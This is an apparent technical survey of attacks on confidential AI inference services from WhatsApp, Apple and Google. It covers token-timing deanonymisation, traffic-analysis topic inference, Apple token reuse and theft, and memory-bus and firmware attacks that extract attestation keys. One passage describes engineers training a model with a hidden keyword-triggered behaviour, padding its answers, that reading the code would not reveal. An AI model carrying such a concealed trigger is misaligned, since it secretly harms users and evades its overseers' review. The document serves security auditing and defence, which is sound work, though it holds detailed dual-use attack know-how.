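| Returns a correct S without a proof | The phone discards the token |
| Fetches the keys with several accounts, in several countries, at the same time | Every phone receives the same keys |
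| Supplies a key without Meta's signature | The phone refuses the key |
| Makes every connection to the chosen CVM fail | The phone stops at the retry limit |

### How region and time shrink the crowd

Even with sound keys and honest answers, the issuing server knows which account requested a token and when. If the phone uses the token soon afterwards, the timing of the anonymous request can link it to that account. WhatsApp weakens this link by fetching tokens in advance, but Hess and colleagues found that the delay between fetching a token and first using it was fairly consistent (TOB-WAPI-4).

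The user's region narrows the search further. Meta's network has roughly 100 entry points, each serving one region, and a phone's token requests and anonymous requests normally arrive through the same one. The relay doesn't hide the region, because Fastly's entry points have a similar layout.

In the reviewers' scenario, an engineer sends all requests from the target's region to one data centre and compares the two sets of logs. The engineer could also run fewer servers there, so that the target is more likely to reach a particular one. The engineer could check a guess by sending messages to the target that lead to an AI request, then watching for that request to arrive.

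A rough estimate of how many people could have sent a given request is:

**people in the region × token requests per person per second × length of the time window in seconds × share with matching traits**

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million people use the service, spread evenly over 100 entry points, and that each person's phone fetches a token once every two days at a random time.

| What the engineer knows about the sender | People who fit |
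|---|---|
| Uses the service | 50,000,000 |
| Connects through a particular entry point | 500,000 |
| Fetched a token during a particular minute | About 170 |
| Has a slow connection, as 1 in 20 people do | About 9 |

For a new service with 500,000 users, the same calculation leaves about two people after the third row, before the engineer knows anything about the connection. Meta's reply that the attack becomes difficult once the service has full traffic is therefore partly right, but traffic is lower at night and in thinly populated regions. A random delay would help at any hour. If phones waited up to 12 hours before using a new token, about 125,000 people would fit the third row. Meta said it planned to change how phones fetch and use tokens to reduce the correlation, and left the finding open.

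The last row of the table reflects finding TOB-WAPI-6. Meta collects data on each user's device type, country code, connection delay and number of messages, any of which could help an insider narrow the group. Hess and colleagues didn't fully review this collection, but found no acknowledgement of the risk in the documents they read. They recommended keeping only coarse figures where possible. Meta replied that it had seen no evidence that its logs could break non-targetability, and made no change. The reviewers rated this finding and the one on region as informational.

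#### Tokens and answers in the app's own logs

An app can undo these privacy protections by logging its tokens. The reviewers found a debugging command in the iPhone app that recorded the masked token, B (TOB-WAPI-5). Meta would learn little from this entry, since the issuing server receives B anyway. Logging an unmasked token would be much worse, because Meta could search for it among the anonymous requests and find the account it belonged to.

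The Android app could also log the whole reply from the protected server if the reply contained an error code or the app couldn't parse it. Meta's specification allowed the company to keep such client data for 30 or 90 days, depending on the type of log. Testers can check for this logging by having a test server return a malformed reply containing a marker, then looking for the marker in the data the app prepares for upload.

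In its October 2026 white paper, Meta says it limits logging on the phone so that the logs reveal nothing identifying before the system selects a CVM. This promise does not cover replies that arrive after the selection, which were also part of the finding.

### Timing in Google's IP-blinding relay

To use Private AI Compute, a phone first proves to an issuing server that it is a genuine device by presenting a certificate from its manufacturer. It then gets a blind signature on its token and presents the token to a proxy run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The proxy opens a tunnel to Google's inference server, and the phone repeats the token exchange with a random value from that server.

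Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of these steps could reveal who sent a request. Each step sets an earliest and a latest time for the request that follows, which limits how many phones could have sent it. If only one person used the service between those times, Google could identify the sender with certainty.

The phone repeats the exchange for every new prompt so that Google can't link two prompts, but this also gives Google a fresh record of the device shortly before each prompt arrives.

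Google replied that heavy traffic hides individual users, and the reviewers rated exploitability low and the overall risk medium. They still called timing the most prominent risk to users' privacy, partly because an attack would be hard to detect.

Google's reply also doesn't cover people whose habits stand out, because a crowd of people sending short requests does little to hide them. The reviewers give the example of someone who regularly uploads large documents. Over time, Google could notice that a very large request tends to arrive just after this person's phone asks for a token. Someone who always sends two requests together might be recognisable in the same way.

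The reviewers understood that Google was developing a mitigation, but Google's published reply relies on existing traffic and gives no figures for that traffic. A useful test would be to mix requests from test accounts into real traffic, try to match the two sets of logs by time and size alone, and count how often the matches are correct. Neither the Google audit nor the Trail of Bits review reports such a measurement.

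### What the length of a message gives away

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the user's internet provider, already knows whose traffic they are watching. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length:

**encrypted size = text size + a small constant**

A trusted execution environment makes no difference here, because the observer measures the data after it has left the protected area.

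Anderson and colleagues noted that Google's system added no padding, so an observer could infer the lengths of requests and answers. They considered this leak too small to exploit by itself in most cases, although knowing the length can help an attacker confirm a guess. The timing of a request can also reveal information about the user. For example, if a phone automatically summarises each call, a burst of traffic shows that a call has just ended.

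Private Processing didn't hide the length of answers either (TOB-WAPI-16). The reviewers describe how Meta engineers could exploit this by training a model to add thousands of invisible characters to its answer whenever a chat contained certain keywords. The engineers could then spot the unusually long answers in the network traffic and use another flaw to target the people who received them. Reading the server's code wouldn't reveal this behavior, because it would be in the model's private weights.

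The reviewers suggested Padmé, a padding scheme that rounds lengths up in small steps. For example, it pads every length from 993 to 1,024 bytes to 1,024. This hides small differences while adding little data, but an answer ten times as long as usual would still stand out. Their other suggestion, a strict maximum length, is more useful against the keyword attack, especially if the server also pads every answer to that maximum.

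Meta agreed with the low severity rating and left the finding open. It said the attack would be sophisticated and would leak minimal information about unidentified users. That is reasonable if the observer is inside Meta's network, but someone watching the user's own connection knows who the user is.

Such an observer could also store the traffic and decrypt it years later, if someone builds a large enough quantum computer (TOB-WAPI-12). Meta said in 2025 that it was working on quantum-resistant encryption for WhatsApp.

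### Guessing the topic from packet sizes and timing

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each word or group of words as soon as the model produces it. Someone observing the network traffic can then see the size of each piece and the time between pieces, instead of only the answer's total length.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this series reveals the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models on ordinary cloud services. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added spaces at random to the questions so that stored answers wouldn't distort the results. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on 20 versions of the question left out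 of the training.

Their main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and the researchers put random guessing at 50 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. The score was 71 percent for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most resistant model.

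The researchers also considered a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations with no false alarms.

A single error could change this projection greatly. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision falls from 100 percent to 10.5 percent if the attacker tries to find half the conversations instead of a fifth, and one false alarm among roughly 2,340 unrelated questions would produce that drop. The test was too small to show how an attack would perform on millions of conversations, as McDonald and Bar Or partly acknowledge when they urge a conservative reading. It also used one narrow topic, and similar questions tend to get similar answers. On the other hand, a real attacker could collect more training data and watch one person over many conversations.

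### Later experiments

*NetEcho* (2025) reports a more ambitious attack that reconstructs both prompts and answers from encrypted traffic. It found the defences in seven common types of deployment ineffective and reported an average success rate of 95 percent. According to *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the method probes the service in advance and matches the recorded traffic to text. It should therefore work best on conversations similar to ones the attacker can produce.

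Pouryousef and colleagues built a public data set of 60,000 interactions by sending 60 prompts, 100 times each, to 10 models on their own server. The prompts fell into six categories, such as summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems. From the answers alone, a classifier identified the category of an unseen prompt 67 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. An observer could probably also recognise a request to summarise a chat by its size, before the answer arrived. The median request for a summary took 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other categories ranged from 78 to 283 bytes.

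They also recorded groups of AI agents working together on tasks such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier that saw only one agent's traffic picked the right task from ten options 67 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. When it saw all the agents' traffic but no data sizes, it was still right more than half the time, so padding alone would not hide what an assistant with several tools is doing.

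These results come from conditions that favoured the observer. The researchers recorded the traffic before it crossed the internet, and every request belonged to a category the classifier had been trained on. A real observer would face delays, other traffic and requests that fit none of the categories.

### What padding costs

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was among the hardest models to protect.

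| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece of the answer | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time (simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Mixing in fake packets (simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even drops this small matter when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4 percent against Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini. At that level, an attacker trying to find a tenth of the conversations on the topic would get more than 40 false alarms for each correct detection. The researchers therefore think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though better classifiers could bring it back.

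Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would protect users better, but it would add delay and a lot of extra data. For text, the delay is probably the bigger problem, since an answer is only a few kilobytes long. A service could avoid most of the leak by waiting until the answer is complete, padding it to a fixed size and sending it all at once. This would suit a summary of unread messages better than a live conversation.

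After the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October. Other providers declined or did not respond. All the main results date from before the fixes.

Neither study tested a confidential inference service. A researcher could test one without special access by recording the traffic between a phone and the relay while sending prompts on two topics. The researcher would first need to check whether the app receives its answer in pieces, which the version of OHTTP that Meta uses allows. The test would also need many unrelated conversations for comparison. If a classifier raised no false alarms in about 30,000 of them, the researcher could say with 95 percent confidence that its false alarm rate is below one in 10,000.

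## Reverse engineering the client software

The client controls whether a user's data leaves the device and where it goes. It also checks the attestation and the transparency log, and encrypts the request. If the app skips one of these steps, the server can't make up for it, even if it works as claimed. For example, WhatsApp's minimum firmware patch levels protect users only if the code that enforces them is on their phones.

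The transparency logs list server software, so they can't reveal a faulty client. Researchers have to examine the app itself, which they can do on a device they own. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does by reading its machine code or watching it run.

Published source code helps, but it may differ from the app that people install. Apple publishes the source of privatecloudcomputed, the program on a user's device that checks Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers before sending them data. Outsiders can't rebuild it and compare the result with the program on their own Macs. The source is also incomplete. In *Too Private to Tell*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced the code that fetches access tokens until it called an Apple library with no public source. They had to trace the rest in the compiled program.

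Hired auditors have an easier job because they can be given the source code. Cure53 (2026) had it when testing the client of ExpressAI, ExpressVPN's AI service, in March 2026. The firm examined how the client encrypts chats and derives keys from the user's master password. It appears to have worked on a staging site, a test copy of the service, so someone would still have to check that customers receive the same code.

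### Five questions about Apple's client

Dittmar and colleagues had no such help when they took apart Apple's client for a study presented at the WiSec security conference in June 2026. They asked:

1. Does the software on the device use the official PCC protocol?
2. Do any undocumented settings affect privacy?
3. Can researchers send PCC requests of their own?
4. How does the model score on standard benchmarks, compared with Apple's claims?
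5. Did Apple build its own model, and how does it differ from others?

The researchers started with an M4 Mac mini running macOS 15.5. They turned off System Integrity Protection, which normally stops people from tampering with Apple's own programs, so they could use Frida, a tool that inserts a researcher's code into a running program. They then confirmed that an iPhone 16 running iOS 26.2 used the same implementation. The iPhone was a Security Research Device, a special iPhone that Apple provides to approved researchers.

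### Following a request through the Mac

Apple divides the work among several background programs. The researchers summarised a text in the Notes app and recorded the messages between these programs with a tool called gxpc. They reconstructed the following route:

1. generativeexperiencesd receives the request from the app.
2. modelmanagerd decides whether a model on the device can handle it.
3. If not, privatecloudcomputed checks the server's attestation and sends the request.
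4. networkserviceproxy supplies the access tokens from the keychain, the Mac's encrypted store for passwords, or fetches new ones.

The client therefore uses the PCC protocol. The researchers also found that on macOS 15.4, making lists and tables, following custom instructions and suggesting email replies sent data to PCC, while rewriting text and generating images did not. They found no setting that would keep everything on the device.

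The paper's conclusion that PCC receives all of a user's emails after the user enables Apple Intelligence is too broad. Its own results show that Mail's automatic preview summaries stayed on the Mac, and that only Mail's separate summary feature and suggested replies used PCC.

### A salt that links two tokens

PCC uses two kinds of anonymous token, both based on blind signatures. Apple's identity service checks the device and issues a token-granting token (TGT). Zhou and colleagues found that a TGT lasts for several days. The device exchanges the TGT, through the relay, for batches of one-time tokens that expire after about 12 hours.

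Each request carries both kinds. A gateway checks the one-time token, and only the server that processes the request can decrypt the TGT.

Dittmar and colleagues extracted the tokens from the keychain and compared them with Privacy Pass, the public standard that Apple follows. Under that standard, a token contains a random nonce. Apple computes the nonce of a one-time token instead:

**nonce = SHA-256(TGT ‖ salt)**

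The salt is an extra value stored with each one-time token. Anyone who has the TGT, the salt and the one-time token can repeat the calculation and confirm that the two tokens belong together.

The researchers class this as a vulnerability because it can reveal which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all three pieces only to the processing server, so an attacker would have to control that server. The server also receives the TGT with every request and could link requests using the TGT alone. The salt adds a connection to the one-time token, which the gateway also sees, so an attacker with data from both the server and the gateway could match the two sets of records.

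Neither token contains a name, but if one of the linked prompts did, the attacker would know who sent the other requests too. The damage should be limited, because each server handles a small share of the traffic and is supposed to delete requests after answering them. The salt is therefore a serious problem only if another protection fails.

### Five experiments with altered tokens

The researchers next changed the tokens in the keychain and watched whether PCC still answered.

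| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Used valid tokens from another Mac: only the TGT, only the one-time tokens, or both | PCC answered in all three cases |
| Gave expired one-time tokens a later expiry date on the Mac | The request failed |
| Restored a one-time token after using it | The token worked between 2 and 5 times, then stopped |
| Replaced the whole TGT with zeros | Apple Intelligence stopped working |
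| Replaced individual fields of the TGT with zeros | PCC rejected a blank challenge or key identifier, but accepted a blank type, nonce and signature, even all together |

The third experiment could easily have misled the researchers, because the Mac might have kept an old connection open or fetched a new token in the background. They restarted the Mac and invalidated the TGT to rule this out. In the fourth experiment, they overwrote the TGT rather than deleting it, because the Mac would have replaced a deleted one.

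#### Reusing one-time tokens

People who control their own Macs could use this flaw to get a few extra requests, but not to access anyone else's data. One possible cause is a delay in sharing the record of used tokens among Apple's gateways, which Apple has to keep until the tokens expire. The risk to privacy is slight because Apple's client doesn't normally reuse tokens.

Dittmar and colleagues found that a device could also get around Apple's limits by fetching six TGTs in a row. Each TGT is good for about 1,000 requests a day, so the device could make roughly 6,000 instead of 1,000. Both flaws mainly harm Apple.

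#### The missing signature check

The missing check gives attackers little advantage today. Apple includes the TGT so that it can act against abusive users in future, but if it did so without checking signatures, those users could evade enforcement by altering their TGTs.

The flaw has a privacy benefit for ordinary users. The nonce and signature are the only fields unique to each TGT, so a modified client that blanked them would give the server less information for linking requests.

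Apple's published server code does contain the check. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason why the live service doesn't enforce it. A setting in that code, enforceTGTValidation, is off by default. With the setting off, the server performs the check but continues even if it fails.

That setting doesn't explain why a blank TGT failed. Zhou and colleagues expected from the code that the server would accept any invalid TGT. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the server had rejected theirs because the features failed on the Mac, but other software along the way could have refused the token. Neither study establishes whether the server accepts a blank TGT.

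### Using somebody else's tokens

The first experiment contradicted Apple's documentation, which says the system verifies that a one-time token "was derived from the TGT". It also showed that tokens work on a device other than the one that requested them, so an attacker could steal tokens and use them on their own device.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this on macOS 26.0. In their scenario, a victim installs a malicious app, which copies the tokens and sends them to an attacker. The app needs no administrator rights, but macOS asks the victim whether to let the app read the keychain. The researchers assume, based on advice on internet forums, that many people would click "Allow", but they did not test this on users.

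The researchers sent so many requests from one Mac that Apple temporarily refused to serve it. After they imported tokens from a second Mac, the first could use PCC again at once. They then used up the second Mac's allowance too. Its owner would have seen only a message that Apple Intelligence was "currently not available". The owner cannot cancel a stolen TGT and must wait for it to expire.

A thief could use the service with the victim's tokens or lock the victim out, but the attack does not reveal the victim's prompts or answers. Apple would have trouble finding the thief because the relay and the anonymous tokens hide who is using the service. This is the most serious of the token flaws for ordinary users, though it requires malware on their computer.

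Zhou and colleagues suggest shortening the lifetime of TGTs and encrypting them with the Secure Enclave, but neither measure would fully prevent theft. To do that, they argue, Apple would have to bind tokens cryptographically to the rightful user without making that user identifiable.

### Apple's response

Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings before submitting the paper. According to their conference slides, Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged. Leaving them unchanged does users little harm where a flaw only allows extra use of a free service, but it also means that the salt still links the tokens.

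Apple did more about token theft. It confirmed the attack by Zhou and colleagues, paid them a bounty and, in macOS 26.2, moved the tokens to a part of the keychain that only programs with special permission from Apple can open. Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could still bypass the permission check or read the tokens from memory. Apple was working on further patches when their paper appeared in April 2026.

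### Whether answers depend on earlier requests

To answer their third question, Dittmar and colleagues built a chat program that sends each prompt directly to privatecloudcomputed, without any chat history. If an answer had drawn on an earlier prompt, that would have been strong evidence that PCC had stored that prompt.

The researchers sent PCC more than 40,000 requests, mostly to run benchmarks, on which its model generally scored below leading competitors. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, they repeated selected requests and got the same results. They conclude that PCC's answers are "state independent", meaning that earlier requests don't affect later answers.

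This is good evidence that PCC was not feeding old prompts to the model in any obvious way, but only weak evidence that PCC deleted them, because a server could keep prompts that the model never reads. PCC also chooses servers at random, so a tester could easily miss data left on one of them. A more sensitive test would put an invented fact in one prompt, ask about it in the next, and repeat this many times with the same TGT.

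The service has also changed since those tests. In June 2026, Apple announced new models, built with technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, now lists a component for longer conversations that has "bounded cross-request state", so some answers may depend on earlier requests by design. A tester would have to check that this state ends with the conversation and never reaches another user.

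### What the experiments could not see

Dittmar and colleagues could observe the client and the responses it received from the server, but not what happened inside the server. For instance, when PCC accepted a blank signature, they could tell that the server had not enforced the check, but not whether it had recorded the failure.

A more important gap is that none of the five experiments gave a false attestation to privatecloudcomputed, the program the researchers identified as doing the client's main job of checking attestations. The experiments tested how Apple controls access to its service, but did not test whether the Mac would refuse a server running unapproved software. The negative tests described earlier could check this.

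### Examining another client

A researcher could adapt the method to another company's app:

1. Set up a device with no personal data on it, and record the exact versions of the app and operating system.
2. List the checks that the client should perform, using the company's documentation and any published source code.
3. Trigger one simple feature and record which programs exchange messages and which network connections they open.
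4. Find the stored tokens and compare each field with the documented format.
5. Begin with a request that works, save a copy of the tokens, then change one field at a time. Restart the client between tests and find out which component refused each request.
6. Run the negative tests for attestation against a test server.
7. Repeat the important tests after updates, and report any flaws to the company before publishing them.

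Device protections are the first obstacle to inspecting client software. An ordinary iPhone doesn't allow it, and Apple decides who gets a research device. On a Mac, researchers can turn off the protections themselves, but this makes the computer much less secure and stops some apps from working. Apple Intelligence remained stable in Dittmar and colleagues' setup, but another client might not run, or might behave differently, with the protections off.

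Some tests no longer require reverse engineering the client, because Apple (2026) has introduced a public interface that lets other companies' apps send prompts to PCC. Apple limits access to members of its small developer programme who have fewer than two million first-time downloads and a special permission (*Accessing Private Cloud Compute*). Researchers who qualify could use the interface to test whether answers depend on earlier requests, but they would still need deeper access to alter tokens or attestations.

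Missing symbols slow the work because the researcher has to infer what each function does. Partial source code can help. Dittmar and colleagues learned from Apple's published code which messages privatecloudcomputed accepts, and used this to build their chat program.

Rate limits restrict testing. Besides the daily limit, Apple sometimes disabled a TGT for one or two months, in one case after 400 consecutive requests in a day. The researchers used more than 60 TGTs from devices in their lab to complete their measurements. Studying the client's checks takes far fewer requests than running a benchmark. Getting around the limits of a live service may break its rules, so it is safer to ask the company first if a study needs more requests.

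## Physical and side-channel attacks on the hardware

Every check described so far assumes that an attacker cannot steal a chip's attestation key or learn secrets from the memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM). In 2025 and 2026, researchers did both, in some cases with equipment a hobbyist could afford and in others with software alone.

### How servers encrypt memory

A server keeps most of a CVM's data in memory modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. The processor encrypts data on its way to a module and decrypts it on the way back, so the wires between them carry only ciphertext. AMD and Intel use forms of AES encryption that mix in the data's physical address, meaning its location in memory. In simplified form:

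**T = E₁(address)**

**ciphertext = E₂(data ⊕ T) ⊕ T**

E₁ and E₂ stand for encryption with secret keys, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Because of T, the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces identical ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* identifies this repetition as a major root cause of the recent physical attacks.

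Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. Someone watching the wires sees only two different ciphertexts there. Once they learn which one means "yes", they can read the rest of the program's answers without the key. The same method works for any data with few possible values.

Intel's older SGX technology for PCs avoided the problem by varying the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel weakened the encryption on servers to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has said a microcode update cannot correct this on existing processors, so a real fix requires new hardware.

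### Devices between the processor and the memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It can record the traffic or interfere with it.

An earlier attack, BadRAM (2024), needed only a tampered memory module. The module reported a false size when the server started, so two addresses pointed to the same memory location, and an attacker could use one to alter data stored under the other. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, and AMD's chips can now report whether they have checked for such duplicate addresses.

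Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven helped develop, evades a check at startup because its interposer behaves normally while the server boots. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay an old copy of it (The Hacker News, 2025). The processor accepts the old copy because it still decrypts correctly at that address.

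WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both as building a dictionary that links ciphertexts to their contents. WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5.

The table also includes a 2026 attack on AMD processors that needs no physical access.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
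|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer costing under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer and recording equipment, about $1,000 | Physical access to the server | A machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Interposer and second-hand recording equipment, under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the host's kernel | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys; a program's signing key on AMD |
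| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | None | Control of the host and its firmware storage | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

### Recovering an Intel key from one signature

Earlier work had put the cost of recording memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons and recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser.

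Their device could watch only one memory channel, while Intel's protection requires a server with at least 16 channels, so they changed the host's kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from main memory instead of from its internal caches, and controlled the protected program's timing to match their recording.

The researchers targeted the Intel program that certifies a machine's attestation keys. To make a signature, this program picks a secret random number, k, and processes it a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the encrypted table entries, then matched each lookup to one of them, which revealed the bits of k.

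Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key, d, from the two numbers that make up the signature, r and s, and the hash of the signed message, h:

**d = (s × k − h) ÷ r**

The calculation is ordinary algebra on remainders after division by a fixed prime number, and it recovered the key from a single signature.

The researchers could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for software running with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

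According to the same post, the attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that calls it a three-minute attack. Either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit, though the attacker also needs control of the kernel.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's ciphertext hiding didn't stop them, because it prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't block a device attached to the memory bus. The key belonged to a program, not to AMD's attestation system, so this experiment did not let them forge AMD attestation reports.

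It is still relevant to WhatsApp, because at the time of the audit Meta's CVMs used OpenSSL for the private keys behind their certificates. An attacker with such a key could impersonate a CVM, though Meta has moved to a new key for each request, which makes this much harder.

### Passing off an unprotected GPU as protected

Chuang and colleagues also used the stolen Intel key to get past the GPU check in an attack on Phala's dstack. They presented a forged Intel report together with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

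The attackers used a genuine report from a GPU that wasn't doing the work, so they did not need to steal an NVIDIA key. Normally the measured software in the CVM ensures that the report describes the GPU in use. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the client can't tell whether that software is running.

Apple's extension to Google Cloud requires a second vendor's root of trust, so a forged Intel report alone should not be enough to defeat it, but the researchers did not test Apple's system.

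### Stealing an AMD key without opening the server

To make a separate attestation key for each patch level, an AMD chip starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form:

**seed for level v = root seed hashed (255 − v) times**

The chip hashes the root seed 246 times to produce the seed for level 9, and 254 times for level 1. Firmware at level 9 can therefore calculate the level 1 seed with eight more hashes, but firmware at level 1 can't reverse the hashes to recover the level 9 seed. Anyone who has the root seed can calculate the keys for every level.

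In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained that seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attacker controls the host and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can often do remotely.

The attack has two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details. The second, BadFuse, targets the fuses, which permanently store the chip's secrets. AMD had blocked software from reading the important fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this mistake to recover the seed.

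The attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version, including one with every security fix. A phone that correctly compares the patch level in the report with the one in AMD's certificate will find no mismatch. Raising the minimum patch level the phone accepts doesn't help either. A client has to reject Milan chips altogether or accept only particular chips whose history it has reason to trust.

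AMD issued a security brief about MilanLaunchy after the embargo ended on May 12, 2026, and the researchers have published the source code for the complete attack. The attack works on one generation of processors, but it does not require anyone to enter the data centre with a soldered device, so the usual objection to hardware attacks does not apply.

### Physical attacks and the promise to exclude the provider

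Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that attacks with a physical interposer are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for the same reason.

This position makes sense for a bank that rents cloud servers, because the bank may trust the cloud company to guard the building but not want every administrator to be able to read its data. It is harder to reconcile with services that promise to exclude the operator. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator.

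Meta includes physical attacks on hosts in its October 2026 threat model and lists data-centre security, hardened software and anonymous routing among its defences. It also says that encryption prevents anyone from inspecting the memory, but TEE.fail showed that an observer can learn secrets from encrypted memory. Meta's paper puts attacks that defeat its attestation method out of scope, reasoning that they would require collusion with the hardware vendors, though Shen and Qin's attack does not require AMD's help.

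The promise that Meta's staff cannot read a chat therefore depends partly on Meta controlling those staff. Users still have more protection than on an ordinary server, where an administrator might read the data with a few commands. None of the attacks in the table targeted Apple's own chips or Google's TPUs, so they provide no evidence about how well either would resist.

### One stolen key can endanger every user

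If the client accepts any genuine chip, an attacker can break one outside the provider's data centre. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) calls this a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack. Each chip has its own key, but the client can't tell from a valid signature whether that key has been stolen.

Hess and colleagues found this weakness in WhatsApp before Private Processing launched (TOB-WAPI-10). Stolen AMD attestation keys were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. In the reviewers' scenario, Meta engineers download such a key and set up an impostor server inside Meta's network. The nonce doesn't stop the attack because the server generates a fresh report for each connection, which the phone accepts before sending the chat.

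The reviewers recommended that phones accept only processors authorised by Meta. They said the phone should read the processor's identity from AMD's certificate rather than from the attestation report. Someone with a stolen key can write anything in the report but can't forge the certificate, which only AMD can sign.

They also advised Meta not to use AMD's alternative attestation key, the VLEK, which a cloud company can load onto its processors. One compromised chip could leak that key, and outsiders could not tell from the resulting reports which chip was responsible.

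### Listing the processors and guarding them

Meta now records each host's processor when it first enrols the machine and later checks for unexpected changes. This approach, called trust on first use, can detect a swapped processor but not one that someone tampered with before enrolment. Meta also publishes a hash of each authorised processor's AMD certificate in Cloudflare's log.

Outsiders can compare the log with certificates for processors whose keys are known to be stolen. A user who exports WhatsApp's transparency report can also check whether the certificate in it appears in the log. Neither check would reveal a key secretly stolen from a listed processor.

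Phones must enforce the list for it to protect users at the moment of connection. Meta's published client checks require all the expected log entries but do not specifically mention the processor's certificate. A tester should therefore run an approved CVM on a genuine AMD processor that is missing from the log and see whether the phone refuses to connect.

The physical safeguards are harder for outsiders to verify. Hess and colleagues recommended that security staff inspect new hardware on arrival, watch its installation and apply numbered tamper-evident seals. They also suggested switches that cut the power if anyone opens a server. The key identifying the server as Meta's would exist only in working memory, so losing power would erase it. Meta would then have to investigate before enrolling the machine again.

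Another approach is to prove where a processor is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a CVM is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. These measures can exclude a hobbyist with a server at home, but they protect much less against an employee of the data centre.

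| Defence | What it makes harder | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| List of enrolled processors | Using a key stolen from an unlisted chip | The list, and whether the client enforces it |
| Custody records and inspections | Installing a tampered machine | Little, unless an independent observer takes part |
| Locked enclosures, seals and power switches | Adding a device to a working server | Little without visiting the data centre |
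| Proof of location | Running an impostor outside approved buildings | The signed evidence, but not who enters the building |
| Random or anonymous routing | Sending a chosen person to a compromised machine | The client's part of the process, but not all of the provider's routing |

Random routing gives less protection against a stolen key than against a tampered server. A single tampered server receives only a small share of the requests, but an engineer who controls the network and has a stolen key could place an impostor in front of every server. The engineer could then read every chat that passed through, without knowing who had sent it.

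### Unencrypted memory and links on the H100

A chat is also exposed after it reaches the GPU, because the H100's memory is unencrypted. That memory is in the same package as the processor, so there is no ordinary slot for an interposer. The GPU also locks access to its memory during certain resets, making it harder to recover data left in the chips. In confidential mode, it disables debugging connections and the performance counters that could leak information to the host.

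The unencrypted NVLink connections between H100 GPUs are more exposed because they leave the package. When a model is split over several GPUs, these links carry users' data or intermediate results computed from it. Meta relies on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. TEE.fail suggests this is risky, since a home-made interposer was enough for a similar attack on main memory. But NVLink is a different technology, and TEE.fail did not try to tap it.

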